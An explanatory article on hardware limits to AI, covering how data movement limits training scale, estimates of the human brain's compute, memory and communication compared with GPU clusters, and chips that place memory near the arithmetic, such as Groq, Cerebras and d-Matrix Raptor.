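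Bandwidth and latency have to improve together, because when one improves, the other soon becomes the limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better interconnects would extend efficient training by at most a factor of 100, but their simulation gives a factor of more than 1,000 if both improve. This difference may be partly because the two researchers doubt that the more optimistic hardware is realistic. If every delay were cut tenfold, a message between chips would take only several times as long as a read from memory, and Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware. Higher bandwidth is easier to buy. Special links that Nvidia already offered for the H100 could raise the limit to about 10³⁰ FLOP, and Nvidia's current racks connect 72 chips with fast links, up from eight.

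Larger batches could extend efficient training further than better hardware could. The baseline assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, which gives batches of about 27 million tokens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A newer formula, which Zhang and colleagues published days before Epoch AI's article, gives about 105 million tokens at that scale. When the simulation uses this formula, efficiency falls at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸.

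That is a long extrapolation, because the experiments behind the formula used at most about 24 billion tokens of text, and a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use some 10,000 times as many. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes using the formula, with a 20% safety margin, to choose batch sizes for runs of up to 152 billion tokens. So other researchers trust the formula at moderate scale, but that doesn't test it at the frontier. The DeepSeek result is even more doubtful, because many of the models behind it were trained on more text per weight than the Chinchilla rule recommends. If the result held, the latency wall could move to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run that size would use more energy than the world produces in a year.

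Shallower, wider models would also help, because they have fewer layers to compute in sequence. In the models that DeepMind trained for its Chinchilla study, those with ten times as many weights had nearly twice as many layers, but the study did not test whether that was the best shape. If developers could keep depth constant as models grow, the limit would rise by many orders of magnitude. Hardly any published research measures how much ability models would lose if their depth stayed constant.

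Using a mixture-of-experts model could raise or lower the limit. Sending each token to one of many experts splits the work into smaller pieces, which lowers efficiency, but it may also allow larger batches. If batch size grows with the square root of the number of experts, as the paper assumes, the limit on H100s rises to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### The largest runs so far

As of September 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1/40 of the baseline efficiency limit and 1/40,000 of the latency wall. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, runs would grow from Grok 4's size to the efficiency limit in a little over two years and to the latency wall in six to seven years.

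Known runs have not kept up that pace lately. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known run more than a year later. This may be partly because leading companies rarely publish their figures, but some have also chosen smaller runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI focused on further training of a smaller model. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. A commenter noted that, because Anthropic said only "most", its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

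The available machines also limit the size of any secret run. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If the whole site trained one model for three months at 40% utilization, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a tenth of the baseline efficiency limit. A run across several sites could be larger. In a 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Runs that large would be big enough for H100s to lose efficiency but would still be far from the latency wall. Epoch AI allowed for runs of up to nine months, and tripling the time from three months would raise both the efficiency limit and the latency wall about ninefold.

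Data movement therefore affects the cost and design of the 2026 clusters, but the evidence doesn't suggest that it has stopped models from improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's data that its models' error in predicting unseen code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

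### When the model writes its own training data

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate its attempts one token at a time, which makes the sequence of dependent steps much longer. At 160 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes over ten minutes. If every update waits for a new round of such attempts, three months allows about 12,600 updates, compared with 2 billion batches at the latency wall.

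On the other hand, the network carries much less data. Thousands of groups of chips can work on separate attempts without exchanging anything until they finish, when they need only the updated weights. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, that means sending 1 terabyte to each copy every ten minutes, or less than 2 GB per second. The groups could even be in different buildings. Developers can also let them begin new attempts before the latest update arrives, although the model then learns partly from attempts made by a slightly older version of itself.

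Running more attempts in each round can therefore use a very large amount of computation. Because decode leaves arithmetic units idle, such a run can occupy far more chips for far longer than its FLOP total suggests. The number of rounds is harder to increase. A skill that required a million successive rounds of ten-minute attempts would take about 20 years to learn, and more chips would help only if they made each attempt faster or if the model could learn more from each round.

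## Does the human brain show that other hardware is needed?

People who think AGI needs exotic hardware often point to the brain, which runs on about 20 watts and has no separate memory. Neurons (nerve cells) send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. A synapse's strength determines how much a spike affects the next neuron, much as a weight does in a neural network. On the usual view, these strengths also hold most of what a person has learned, so the brain stores information and calculates with it in the same place.

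Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (quoted in Steve Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*) that GPUs have far less memory bandwidth relative to their computing speed than the brain does. GPUs of about 2022 could do 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second from memory, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. In the brain the ratio is close to 1 to 1, because every synapse is its own memory. A GPU that needed a new byte for every operation would leave its arithmetic units idle 99.9% of the time.

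The ratio of 1,000 holds for low-precision arithmetic and is lower at 16 bits. The same mismatch already occurs when language models decode. Because of it, a GPU running a brain-like computation would leave most of its arithmetic capacity unused. Whether the GPU would also be too slow depends on how much arithmetic, memory and communication the brain uses in total.

The brain proves that its design is sufficient for intelligence, but not that the design is necessary. Evolution had to work with slow components and very little power. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is a workaround for slow nerve signals, a problem that chips don't have.

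### How much arithmetic does the brain do?

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does.

The "mechanistic" method counts events in the brain. Carlsmith starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. He then allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, including the compute for learning, and gets 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

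The "functional" method estimates the computing power software needs to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales that up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does and the retina may not be typical of the rest of the brain.

The "limit" method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A 20-watt brain therefore cannot erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, and if every FLOP erases at least one bit, it cannot exceed that many FLOP/s either. The true figure is probably far lower, because a typical spike in the cortex uses billions of times more energy than the minimum for one bit, and Byrnes points out that much of the energy only carries signals along nerve fibres, which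 involves no calculation.

Finally, the "communication" method uses the amount of information moving around the brain as evidence of how much computing it can do. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly and did not vet its estimates.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. One H100 delivers almost exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. In 2020 Carlsmith compared the estimates with Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion and performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top machine in the June 2026 ranking from TOP500 (2026) performs 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but the largest AI clusters are not on the list. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Express Tribune (2026) that this machine would not make the top five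 if the big cloud companies submitted their systems.

None of this answers Cannell, because GPUs already have an excess of arithmetic capacity. Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth are plentiful enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, and warns that the estimates therefore don't show which real computers could match a person. Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser on the project, told Carlsmith that a conventional computer might have large overheads because it keeps memory and processing apart. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran short of memory when simulating a brain. The synaptic weights would have taken up 10,000 terabytes, more than the machine could store, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

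### Counting messages instead of calculations

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares how fast brains and computers communicate, measured in traversed edges per second (TEPS). This is the score in Graph500, a supercomputer benchmark that uses a huge random network of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). The computer starts at one node, finds all its neighbours, then all of their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every node it can. Following an edge means looking up a location in memory or sending a message to another processor, and involves hardly any arithmetic.

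In the brain, neurons are the nodes, synapses are the edges, and each spike that crosses a synapse counts as one traversal. AI Impacts multiplies 1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1–2 spikes per second to get 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ traversed edges per second (TEPS). The best computer in 2014 reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, near the bottom of that range.

GPU clusters have since passed most of this range. NVIDIA reported 4.1 × 10¹⁴ TEPS on the November 2025 list, using 8,192 H100s in a commercial data centre in Dallas. That is 23 times the lowest estimate for the brain and about two-thirds of the highest. Until then, machines built from conventional processors had held the record, including Fugaku, which was first on 11 consecutive lists according to Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in Graph500 rankings* (2025). NVIDIA's engineers achieved more than twice the performance of comparable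 systems by letting the GPUs send messages directly to one another and by bundling small messages into larger ones.

The result still supports part of Cannell's argument. Each H100 traversed about 50 billion edges per second, and its arithmetic units could have done about 20,000 operations in the time each edge took. One H100 is enough for Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but matching the brain's TEPS at the speed of the record run would take between 360 and 12,800. So GPUs are hundreds or thousands of times worse at matching the brain's communication than at matching its arithmetic, and a company can make up the difference by buying more of them.

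Graph500's benchmark networks differ from the brain in ways that could affect how well a score carries over to a simulated brain. The record network had 2.2 trillion nodes, more than the brain's roughly 100 billion neurons, but benchmark nodes average about 32 links each, while neurons have several thousand. AI Impacts expects the difference in links to matter little, and thinks the benchmark's random links may be harder to handle than the brain's, many of which could be local. The estimate also ignores communication inside neurons.

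A more serious difference is timing. At the record speed, crossing the network's 35 trillion edges takes about 85 milliseconds. A real-time brain simulation might have to deliver each round of spikes within a millisecond, before the next one starts. This may be feasible, since messages between chips take microseconds, but bundling makes some messages wait for others. A cluster could therefore do well on Graph500 and still simulate a brain slower than real time.

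The cost of matching the brain's TEPS has also fallen more slowly than AI Impacts hoped. At the prices AI Impacts used, it was $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, and their best guess was that it would drop below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years. The record run came eleven years after the rankings behind that forecast. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, matching the brain at that run's efficiency costs $720 to $26,000 an hour.

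### One gaming card or a thousand GPUs?

Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, the best gaming card of early 2023, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a top gaming PC of 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. Two people replied that he had badly underestimated how much memory it would need. One made much the same argument as Cannell, and the other was a computer engineer who works on inference accelerators. The table shows their calculations.

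| | Byrnes | Commenter arguing like Cannell | Accelerator engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴, stored as 10¹⁵ entries | 6.8 × 10¹³ |
| Calculations per entry per second | 0.1 to 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Memory | 10 GB, later 100 GB | no total given | 68 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 TB/s is plenty | 100 TB/s | no total given |
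| Machine | one RTX 4090 | 100 RTX 4090s | 960 A100s |

Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method but uses the low end of the ranges, 10¹⁴ synapses and one FLOP per spike. His upper result, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, is close to the RTX 4090's 8.3 × 10¹³. He considers that result very conservative because he expects well-designed software to need perhaps a hundredth as much computation as a simulation of neurons.

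To estimate the brain's memory, Byrnes compares it with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He guesses that GPT-3's 175 billion weights would compress to about 100 GB, and that it knows about 100 times as much as one person in areas they share, such as vocabulary and celebrity gossip. A person's knowledge of this kind would then take up 1 GB. Byrnes thinks it occupies about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold 10 GB. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 GB. The RTX 4090 reads 1,000 GB per second, so it could read all 10 GB 100 times a second.

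The commenter who argues like Cannell calculates the required bandwidth from the spike rate. If 10¹⁴ spikes cross synapses every second and each requires a one-byte weight, the machine has to read 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which is 100 times what an RTX 4090 can do. That calculation is correct, but it leaves out memory capacity. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 TB, and a hundred RTX 4090s have only 2.4 TB between them. It would take about 4,200 RTX 4090s, or 1,250 data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each, to hold 100 TB. Byrnes reports that Cannell himself estimated that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required.

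To estimate the brain's computation, the accelerator engineer multiplies 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates per second. Seventeen H100s could do that much arithmetic at their highest rated speed, but real programs never reach that speed, so the engineer raises the number to 48. Those 48 cards have only 3.84 TB of memory, under 6% of the 68 TB needed to store one byte per connection. The engineer therefore multiplies the number of cards by 20, to 960. At $25,000 each, they would cost $24 million, or perhaps $50 million with everything else, which the engineer calls "a drop in the bucket" for AI companies.

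The two sides roughly agree on the number of synapses but disagree about whether an AGI has to reproduce what each synapse does, how much its knowledge can be compressed, and whether a GPU can skip inactive synapses.

### Copying neurons or doing their job

Byrnes thinks that estimates based on counting synapses mistakenly measure the work of simulating the brain's parts instead of the work of getting the same results. A laptop, for example, can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes thousands of times as much work. His later example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. Reproducing the console perfectly took a 3-gigahertz PC, but emulators good enough to play the games ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

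Emulating a brain means reproducing its activity in enough detail that the copy behaves like the original. This can have very different requirements from just doing the same tasks as well as the brain does. Chess programs that beat every human can run on networks of under 50 million weights, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano used a comparison of this kind to argue that an AI with no more computing power than a crow's brain might outperform human scientists if it were designed for science.

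The accelerator engineer holds that a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its strength and adds the result to a running total, so a machine must do the same for every synapse. Byrnes replies with a model in which a branch of a neuron fires only if about ten neighbouring synapses receive spikes together. Software could replace each cluster with a simple logical test and might not need to represent the individual synapses. Groups of about 100 neurons may also work as single units, which would allow further savings. The engineer partly agrees, saying that passenger planes don't flap their wings and that people would probably find something better than the brain's circuits.

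The calculator example works because engineers know what a calculator computes. Nobody knows this for the cortex, so nobody can say how much of its activity a program could leave out. Byrnes says outright that he does not justify the factor of 100. David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, argued in reply to Byrnes for about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, which would raise the total to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes's own main doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and build an AGI by brute force instead. In that case the first AGIs could need much more hardware than a brain-based estimate suggests, though the brain could no longer be used to estimate how much.

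### What the brain knows and how much it could store

In June 2024 Byrnes corrected the estimate of the brain's memory to at most about 100 GB, after a commenter brought up Kim Peek, who reportedly knew 9,000 books almost by heart. At one megabyte per book, that is 9 GB. Byrnes thinks efficient compression could bring it down to about 3 GB, but Peek also memorized telephone directories, which are harder to compress, and knew everything else a person has to know.

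Byrnes kept the 75% estimate, explaining that it already allowed for errors of this size. The correction still matters for the gaming PC, because an RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, enough for 10 GB but not 100 GB. Even if 100 GB did fit, the card could read through it only 10 times per second instead of 100. Byrnes partly answers this by pointing out that people often need a hint before they remember something, which suggests that the brain doesn't search its whole memory for each thought. A program could then keep most of its knowledge in slower memory and fetch it when something pointed to it. The correction hardly matters for a data-centre GPU, because a single Rubin chip has 288 GB.

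Byrnes also acknowledged confusing the information a brain holds with its capacity to hold it. A large model trained on a single word has learned almost nothing but has room for much more. Developers often find that training a large model and then compressing it works better than training a small one. Byrnes suggests that the spare capacity keeps track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why the brain has a thousand synapses for each bit that Byrnes originally thought it stored.

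If so, the extra memory is mainly for learning, and a finished AGI could do without it. But Byrnes expects a real AGI to go on learning while it works, so it might still need the large version. He answers with a guess that fewer than 1% of spikes are involved in updating these hypotheses, and that the rest could use a compressed model. Much of the case for the single gaming card depends on this guess.

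The commenter who argues like Cannell objects that compressing knowledge increases the computation needed to use it. A compact neural model of a three-dimensional scene uses all its weights to work out the colour of a single point, whereas a large lookup table needs only a few steps. On this view, the brain uses many synapses so that each thought takes little computation, and compressing its knowledge into 10 GB would increase the arithmetic.

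Byrnes tests this objection against GPT-3. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and the cortex does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a 0.3-second thought takes about 3 × 10¹² FLOP. Byrnes puts a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3 at 3 × 10¹¹, a tenth as much, so the compact model seems to need less arithmetic than the brain. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight for the two passes gives about 10¹² instead, which reduces the advantage to a factor of three. The commenter found the brain and GPT-3 about equal, within the uncertainty. These estimates give no sign that the brain's large number of synapses reduces the arithmetic it needs. The synapses may reduce the training data it needs, since the commenter estimates that a person learns language from several hundred times less data than GPT-3 did.

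Another commenter pointed out that the comparison assumes GPT-3 already contained everything needed for human-level language, even though how much capacity that takes is still in dispute.

### Skipping the silent synapses

Most synapses are silent at any moment, but GPUs run fastest on dense matrices, in which every number takes part in the calculation, and cannot easily skip scattered zeros. The commenter who argues like Cannell estimates that each patch of cortex has at most a tenth of the connections it could have. As dense matrices, 10¹⁴ synapses would therefore become 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros. Updating them all 100 times per second takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. Only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second, so at least 99.9% of those operations would have no effect.

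The engineer's sum similarly assumes that the machine updates every synapse 1,000 times per second, whether or not anything has happened there. Carlsmith notes that counting time steps in this way, instead of spikes, is one of the main ways to reach estimates of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s or more.

The commenter's figure of 100 cards uses the dense count for arithmetic but the sparse count for memory. If the cards had to read 10¹⁵ one-byte entries 100 times per second, the job would take 100,000 RTX 4090s. 100 cards are enough only if the software reads just the synapses that carry a spike.

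Programmers can store all of a neuron's outgoing synapses in one continuous list and read the list whenever the neuron fires, which suits memory that delivers data in blocks. But each entry must give the synapse's destination as well as its strength. Identifying one of 100 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so each synapse needs about six bytes instead of one, and storing all the brain's synapses takes 600 TB. Local wiring would shorten the addresses. The Graph500 record is good evidence that GPUs can handle this kind of irregular work, though much of their arithmetic capacity sits idle.

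A GPU can fetch one set of weights and apply it to thousands of patches of an image, just as it can read a language model's weights once to serve many users. This contradicts the engineer's further claim that a computer needs a copy in memory for every place where the brain repeats an operation, as it does when detecting edges across the visual field. The brain cannot reuse one set of weights in many places, which is one reason to think that its synapse count overstates what software would need.

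Batching could also reduce the cost of running many copies of the same AGI, although scattered spikes would limit the saving because different copies would need different synapses. If each copy kept learning separately, their weights would gradually diverge and the operator would lose much of this saving. Continual learning could therefore make memory a bigger problem for AGI than it is for today's chatbots.

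### The largest estimates still describe a GPU cluster

The next table converts the main estimates into numbers of Nvidia Rubin chips. Each row covers only one requirement, but a real machine would have to meet several at once.

| Requirement | Amount | Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 |
| Byrnes's corrected limit on stored information | 100 GB | 1 |
| One byte read for every spike through a synapse | 100 TB/s | 6 |
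| Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 25 |
| The accelerator engineer's memory estimate | 68 TB | 240 |
| One byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses | 100 TB | 350 |
| The same, with each synapse's destination | 600 TB | 2,100 |
| Weights in Izhikevich's simulation | 10,000 TB | 35,000 |
| Level that Carlsmith thinks under 10% likely to be too low | 10²¹ FLOP/s | 250,000 |

A 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips would meet every requirement except the last. The largest known AI data centre, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, comes within a third of that target. The estimate of 12,800 H100s for the brain's communication is also well within the size of existing clusters.

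The brain's real advantage is that it uses much less power. A 100-megawatt site uses 2.5 kilowatts per chip, so the 350 chips that could store one byte per synapse would draw about 875 kilowatts, some 44,000 times as much as a brain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $88 per hour. Byrnes, who expects a much smaller machine, also argues that electricity costs would not be an obstacle. His example is a chip that uses 1,000 times as much power as a brain and costs $2 per hour to run. Neither cost would stop a company from building an AGI, though a robot could not carry the larger machine.

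## What do chips with memory close to the arithmetic gain and give up?

The brain stores information where it uses it, and several chips sold or announced in 2026 partly do the same. Some can read their memory a thousand times faster than a GPU can read its own, but the fastest hold far less data. So far these chips have run existing kinds of models faster, but none has run a model that a GPU cluster could not.

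### Flash memory beside the processor

The smallest change to a GPU would be to replace some of its HBM with flash, the kind of memory that stores photos on a phone. High-bandwidth flash, which SanDisk proposed and SK Hynix later helped develop, stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks ordinary memory dies. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack would hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and deliver the same 1.6 TB/s, but use up to twice the power.

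Repeated writing wears flash out, and each read takes microseconds and fetches at least 4 kilobytes. Flash can still hold the weights of a finished language model, because they don't change and the chip reads them in a known order. The KV cache changes with every token, so it has to stay in ordinary memory, as would the weights of a model that kept learning while it worked. Ma and Patterson therefore want flash to supplement HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a series of reports from a chip designers' conference, however, calls the usability of high-bandwidth flash "extremely limited".

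Reading a full flash stack takes about 0.3 seconds, ten times as long as reading a full HBM4 stack, because the flash stack holds more data but has no more bandwidth. Mixture-of-experts models would benefit most, since they store many weights but use few for each token. A chip with eight flash stacks could hold 4 TB of weights and read the 50 GB needed for one token in about 4 milliseconds.

### Arithmetic on top of memory

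Data from HBM enters a GPU's processor through its edges, which limits the number of wires. If the processor sits on top of the memory, vertical wires can connect the two across their whole surface. These wires are also shorter, so moving a byte takes less energy. In the simpler version Ma and Patterson describe, the bottom layer of an ordinary HBM stack does the arithmetic, which leaves the bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power by a factor of two or three. A custom stack can also raise the bandwidth.

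The startup d-Matrix chose a custom stack of 3D DRAM for its second-generation chip, Raptor (Knight, 2026, *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*). Each Raptor card reads its memory at 100 TB/s, according to Tom's Hardware, which is five times as fast as a Rubin GPU. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reports in *美新創d-Matrix推AI推論晶片 Raptor 頻寬密度宣稱超越輝達Rubin 20倍* that each card holds 32 GB, a ninth of Rubin's capacity, and that d-Matrix plans clusters of up to 72 cards. The company says moving a gigabyte takes less than a thirteenth of the energy that HBM uses.

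A stack is harder to cool than chips side by side because it has less surface. Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic units at a lower speed and voltage. This would slow training but have little effect on decode, when those units are mostly idle. They also think the industry may need a standard way of connecting processors to the memory beneath them.

### Weights that never leave the chip

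Groq and Cerebras went further and kept the weights in SRAM on the processor. Nvidia obtained Groq's technology in a $20 billion deal in December 2025 and now sells the Groq 3 chip, which has about 500 MB of SRAM and no HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of 256 chips holds 128 GB and reads it at 40,000 TB/s, or about 156 TB/s per chip.

In such a rack the weights stay in place, and the list of numbers for each token travels from chip to chip. The software that prepares the program fixes in advance what every chip will do in every clock cycle, so the chips don't lose time to unpredictable delays. A message takes 0.35 microseconds to get from one chip to the next, compared with about 1 microsecond per hop in the earlier GPU example.

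Cerebras makes a single processor out of a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. According to *Cerebras上市市值600亿美元，晶圆级芯片对赌蒸馏速度* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅, the wafer has 56 times the area of Nvidia's largest GPU, and half of it is SRAM, which provides 44 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s. Cerebras's newer system, the CS-4, has three faster wafers that together have a memory bandwidth of 129,600 TB/s and draw 125 to 135 kilowatts, according to 快科技's *30倍速度碾压英伟达GPU！Cerebras发布CS-4加速器* (2026).

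If a model is too big for one wafer, engineers place successive layers on successive wafers. The link between wafers adds little time to decode, though 虎嗅 considers it a serious weakness because it carries only 150 GB per second, less than a sixth of what one Nvidia GPU can send. The numbers for one token of DeepSeek-V3 take up 14 kilobytes, which cross the link in a tenth of a microsecond. Each crossing also has a delay of about 5 microseconds, so a model on 23 wafers would lose about a tenth of a millisecond per token to its 22 crossings. The CS-4 cuts the delay to 2 microseconds.

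These machines largely answer Cannell's complaint about GPUs. At the arithmetic speeds their makers quote, a Groq 3 rack does about eight operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and a CS-4 does about six. A Rubin GPU does about 200, and Cannell estimated that the brain does roughly one.

These chips give up memory capacity, which is hard to regain. 虎嗅 reports that SRAM cells did not shrink between two recent generations of manufacturing. Cerebras has already filled its wafer, so adding memory would mean removing arithmetic units. Tom's Hardware reports that Cerebras instead plans to stack ordinary memory on the wafer, in a system two generations away.

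That plan supports Ma and Patterson's judgment that SRAM alone is not enough. The Groq 3 chip has no external memory, but the Rubin GPUs beside it have plenty. NVIDIA says the two kinds of chip jointly compute every layer of a model. Long contexts are one reason to pair them. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, one user's 100,000-token context takes up 7 GB, which would fill 14 Groq chips.

### Arithmetic inside the memory

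The design furthest from a GPU puts small processors into the memory dies, next to the banks of cells that store the data. Ma and Patterson call this processing-in-memory, and use "processing-near-memory" for designs such as Raptor, which put the processor on its own die close to the memory. Samsung, SK Hynix and UPMEM have made versions of processing-in-memory. Its bandwidth per watt can be 5 to 10 times that of standard memory, compared with 2 to 5 times for processing-near-memory.

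Even so, Ma and Patterson prefer putting processors near the memory in data centres, rather than on the memory chip itself. A factory process that suits memory produces slow, power-hungry processors, and each processor takes up space that could store data. The combined chips would also sell in smaller numbers than standard memory and cost more per gigabyte.

Their biggest objection to processing-in-memory concerns software. Each processor works on a bank of perhaps 32 to 64 MB, so programmers would have to divide a model with a trillion one-byte weights into at least 16,000 pieces that rarely exchange data. Processing-near-memory allows pieces of 16 to 32 GB, so 32 to 63 would be enough. The two researchers think processing-in-memory could work on phones, where models are small and have one user.

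Patel and Singh call processing-in-memory the most promising near-term response to the memory wall, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. But the disagreement may be mostly about terminology, because they survey processing-in-memory together with near-memory designs. They also expect it to complement GPUs, not replace them.

### How many chips hold a trillion weights?

A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 GB. The table shows how many units of each kind could hold it, with no space left for users' context. The last column shows how long a unit takes to read everything it stores, which is its capacity divided by its bandwidth.

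| Unit | Memory | Bandwidth | Units for a trillion weights | Time to read its whole memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth flash stack | 512 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 | 310 ms |
| Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 4 | 15 ms |
| Raptor card | 32 GB | 100 TB/s | 32 | 0.3 ms |
| Cerebras wafer (WSE-3) | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 23 | 0.002 ms |
| Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB | 156 TB/s | 2,000 | 0.003 ms |

Processing-in-memory would need at least 21 stacks the size of HBM4, and probably more, because the processors take up some of the space.

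The 2,000 Groq chips would fill eight racks, while one rack of Rubin GPUs could hold twenty such models. The Cerebras version would need eight CS-4s, at three wafers each, and about a megawatt of power. An operator needs enough users willing to pay for speed to justify that much equipment, and each user's context takes up more of the scarce memory.

### How fast they run

All the speeds in the next table are for a single user.

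| Machine | Model | Tokens per second | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 rack | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm |
| Cerebras CS-4 | GPT-OSS-120B | over 4,400 | Cerebras |
| Cerebras wafers | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| Raptor cards | GLM-5.2 | 2,121 | d-Matrix |
| Raptor cards | Kimi K3 | 785 | d-Matrix |

An outside tester measured the Groq figure, but the conditions favoured Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware, Artificial Analysis sent one request at a time to a private service, while the rival services were handling ordinary customers. The next-fastest service reached about 870 tokens per second and, according to Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026), ran on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras chips also use SRAM, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap between SRAM chips and GPUs. The model tested, Gemma 4 31B, also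 fits easily in one rack. Nvidia gave no result for a model with a trillion weights, for which memory capacity would be the main difficulty.

Memory bandwidth no longer explains these speeds. A Groq rack could read Gemma's 31 GB of weights in under a microsecond and do the arithmetic in even less time, yet each token took about 290 microseconds, long enough for a chip to send about 800 messages to its neighbour one after another. Most of that time is therefore probably delay between steps that have to happen in order, which faster memory would hardly reduce.

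The clearest comparison with GPUs is GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers in a Standard mode and an Ultrafast mode that runs on Cerebras chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes Ultrafast as up to 14 times faster, which implies about 54 tokens per second for Standard. Part of that gap is a business decision, because GPUs would run faster with smaller batches, but at a higher price.

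OpenAI has since done this. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that a newer model runs up to eight times faster than its Standard mode on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, thanks to software that OpenAI improved with help from its own models. DoNews' *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版，速度提升8倍* (2026), an automatically written news brief, also reports an eightfold speedup for GPT-6.1 Sol, at six times the price.

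### Who has adopted them

OpenAI is the largest known customer for Cerebras's wafers. In January 2026 it agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for $10 billion, according to 杨's *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*. The next month it released a small coding model that produced more than 1,000 tokens per second on the wafers. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* calls this the first GPT model that did not run on Nvidia chips.

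The arrangement is not exclusive. When OpenAI chose Nvidia GPUs for the fast mode of GPT-6.1 Sol in autumn 2026, Cerebras's shares fell 20% in a week. 杨 reports that Citi analysts told investors not to read too much into the choice, because they expect new models to run first on a laboratory's own chips and move to Cerebras later.

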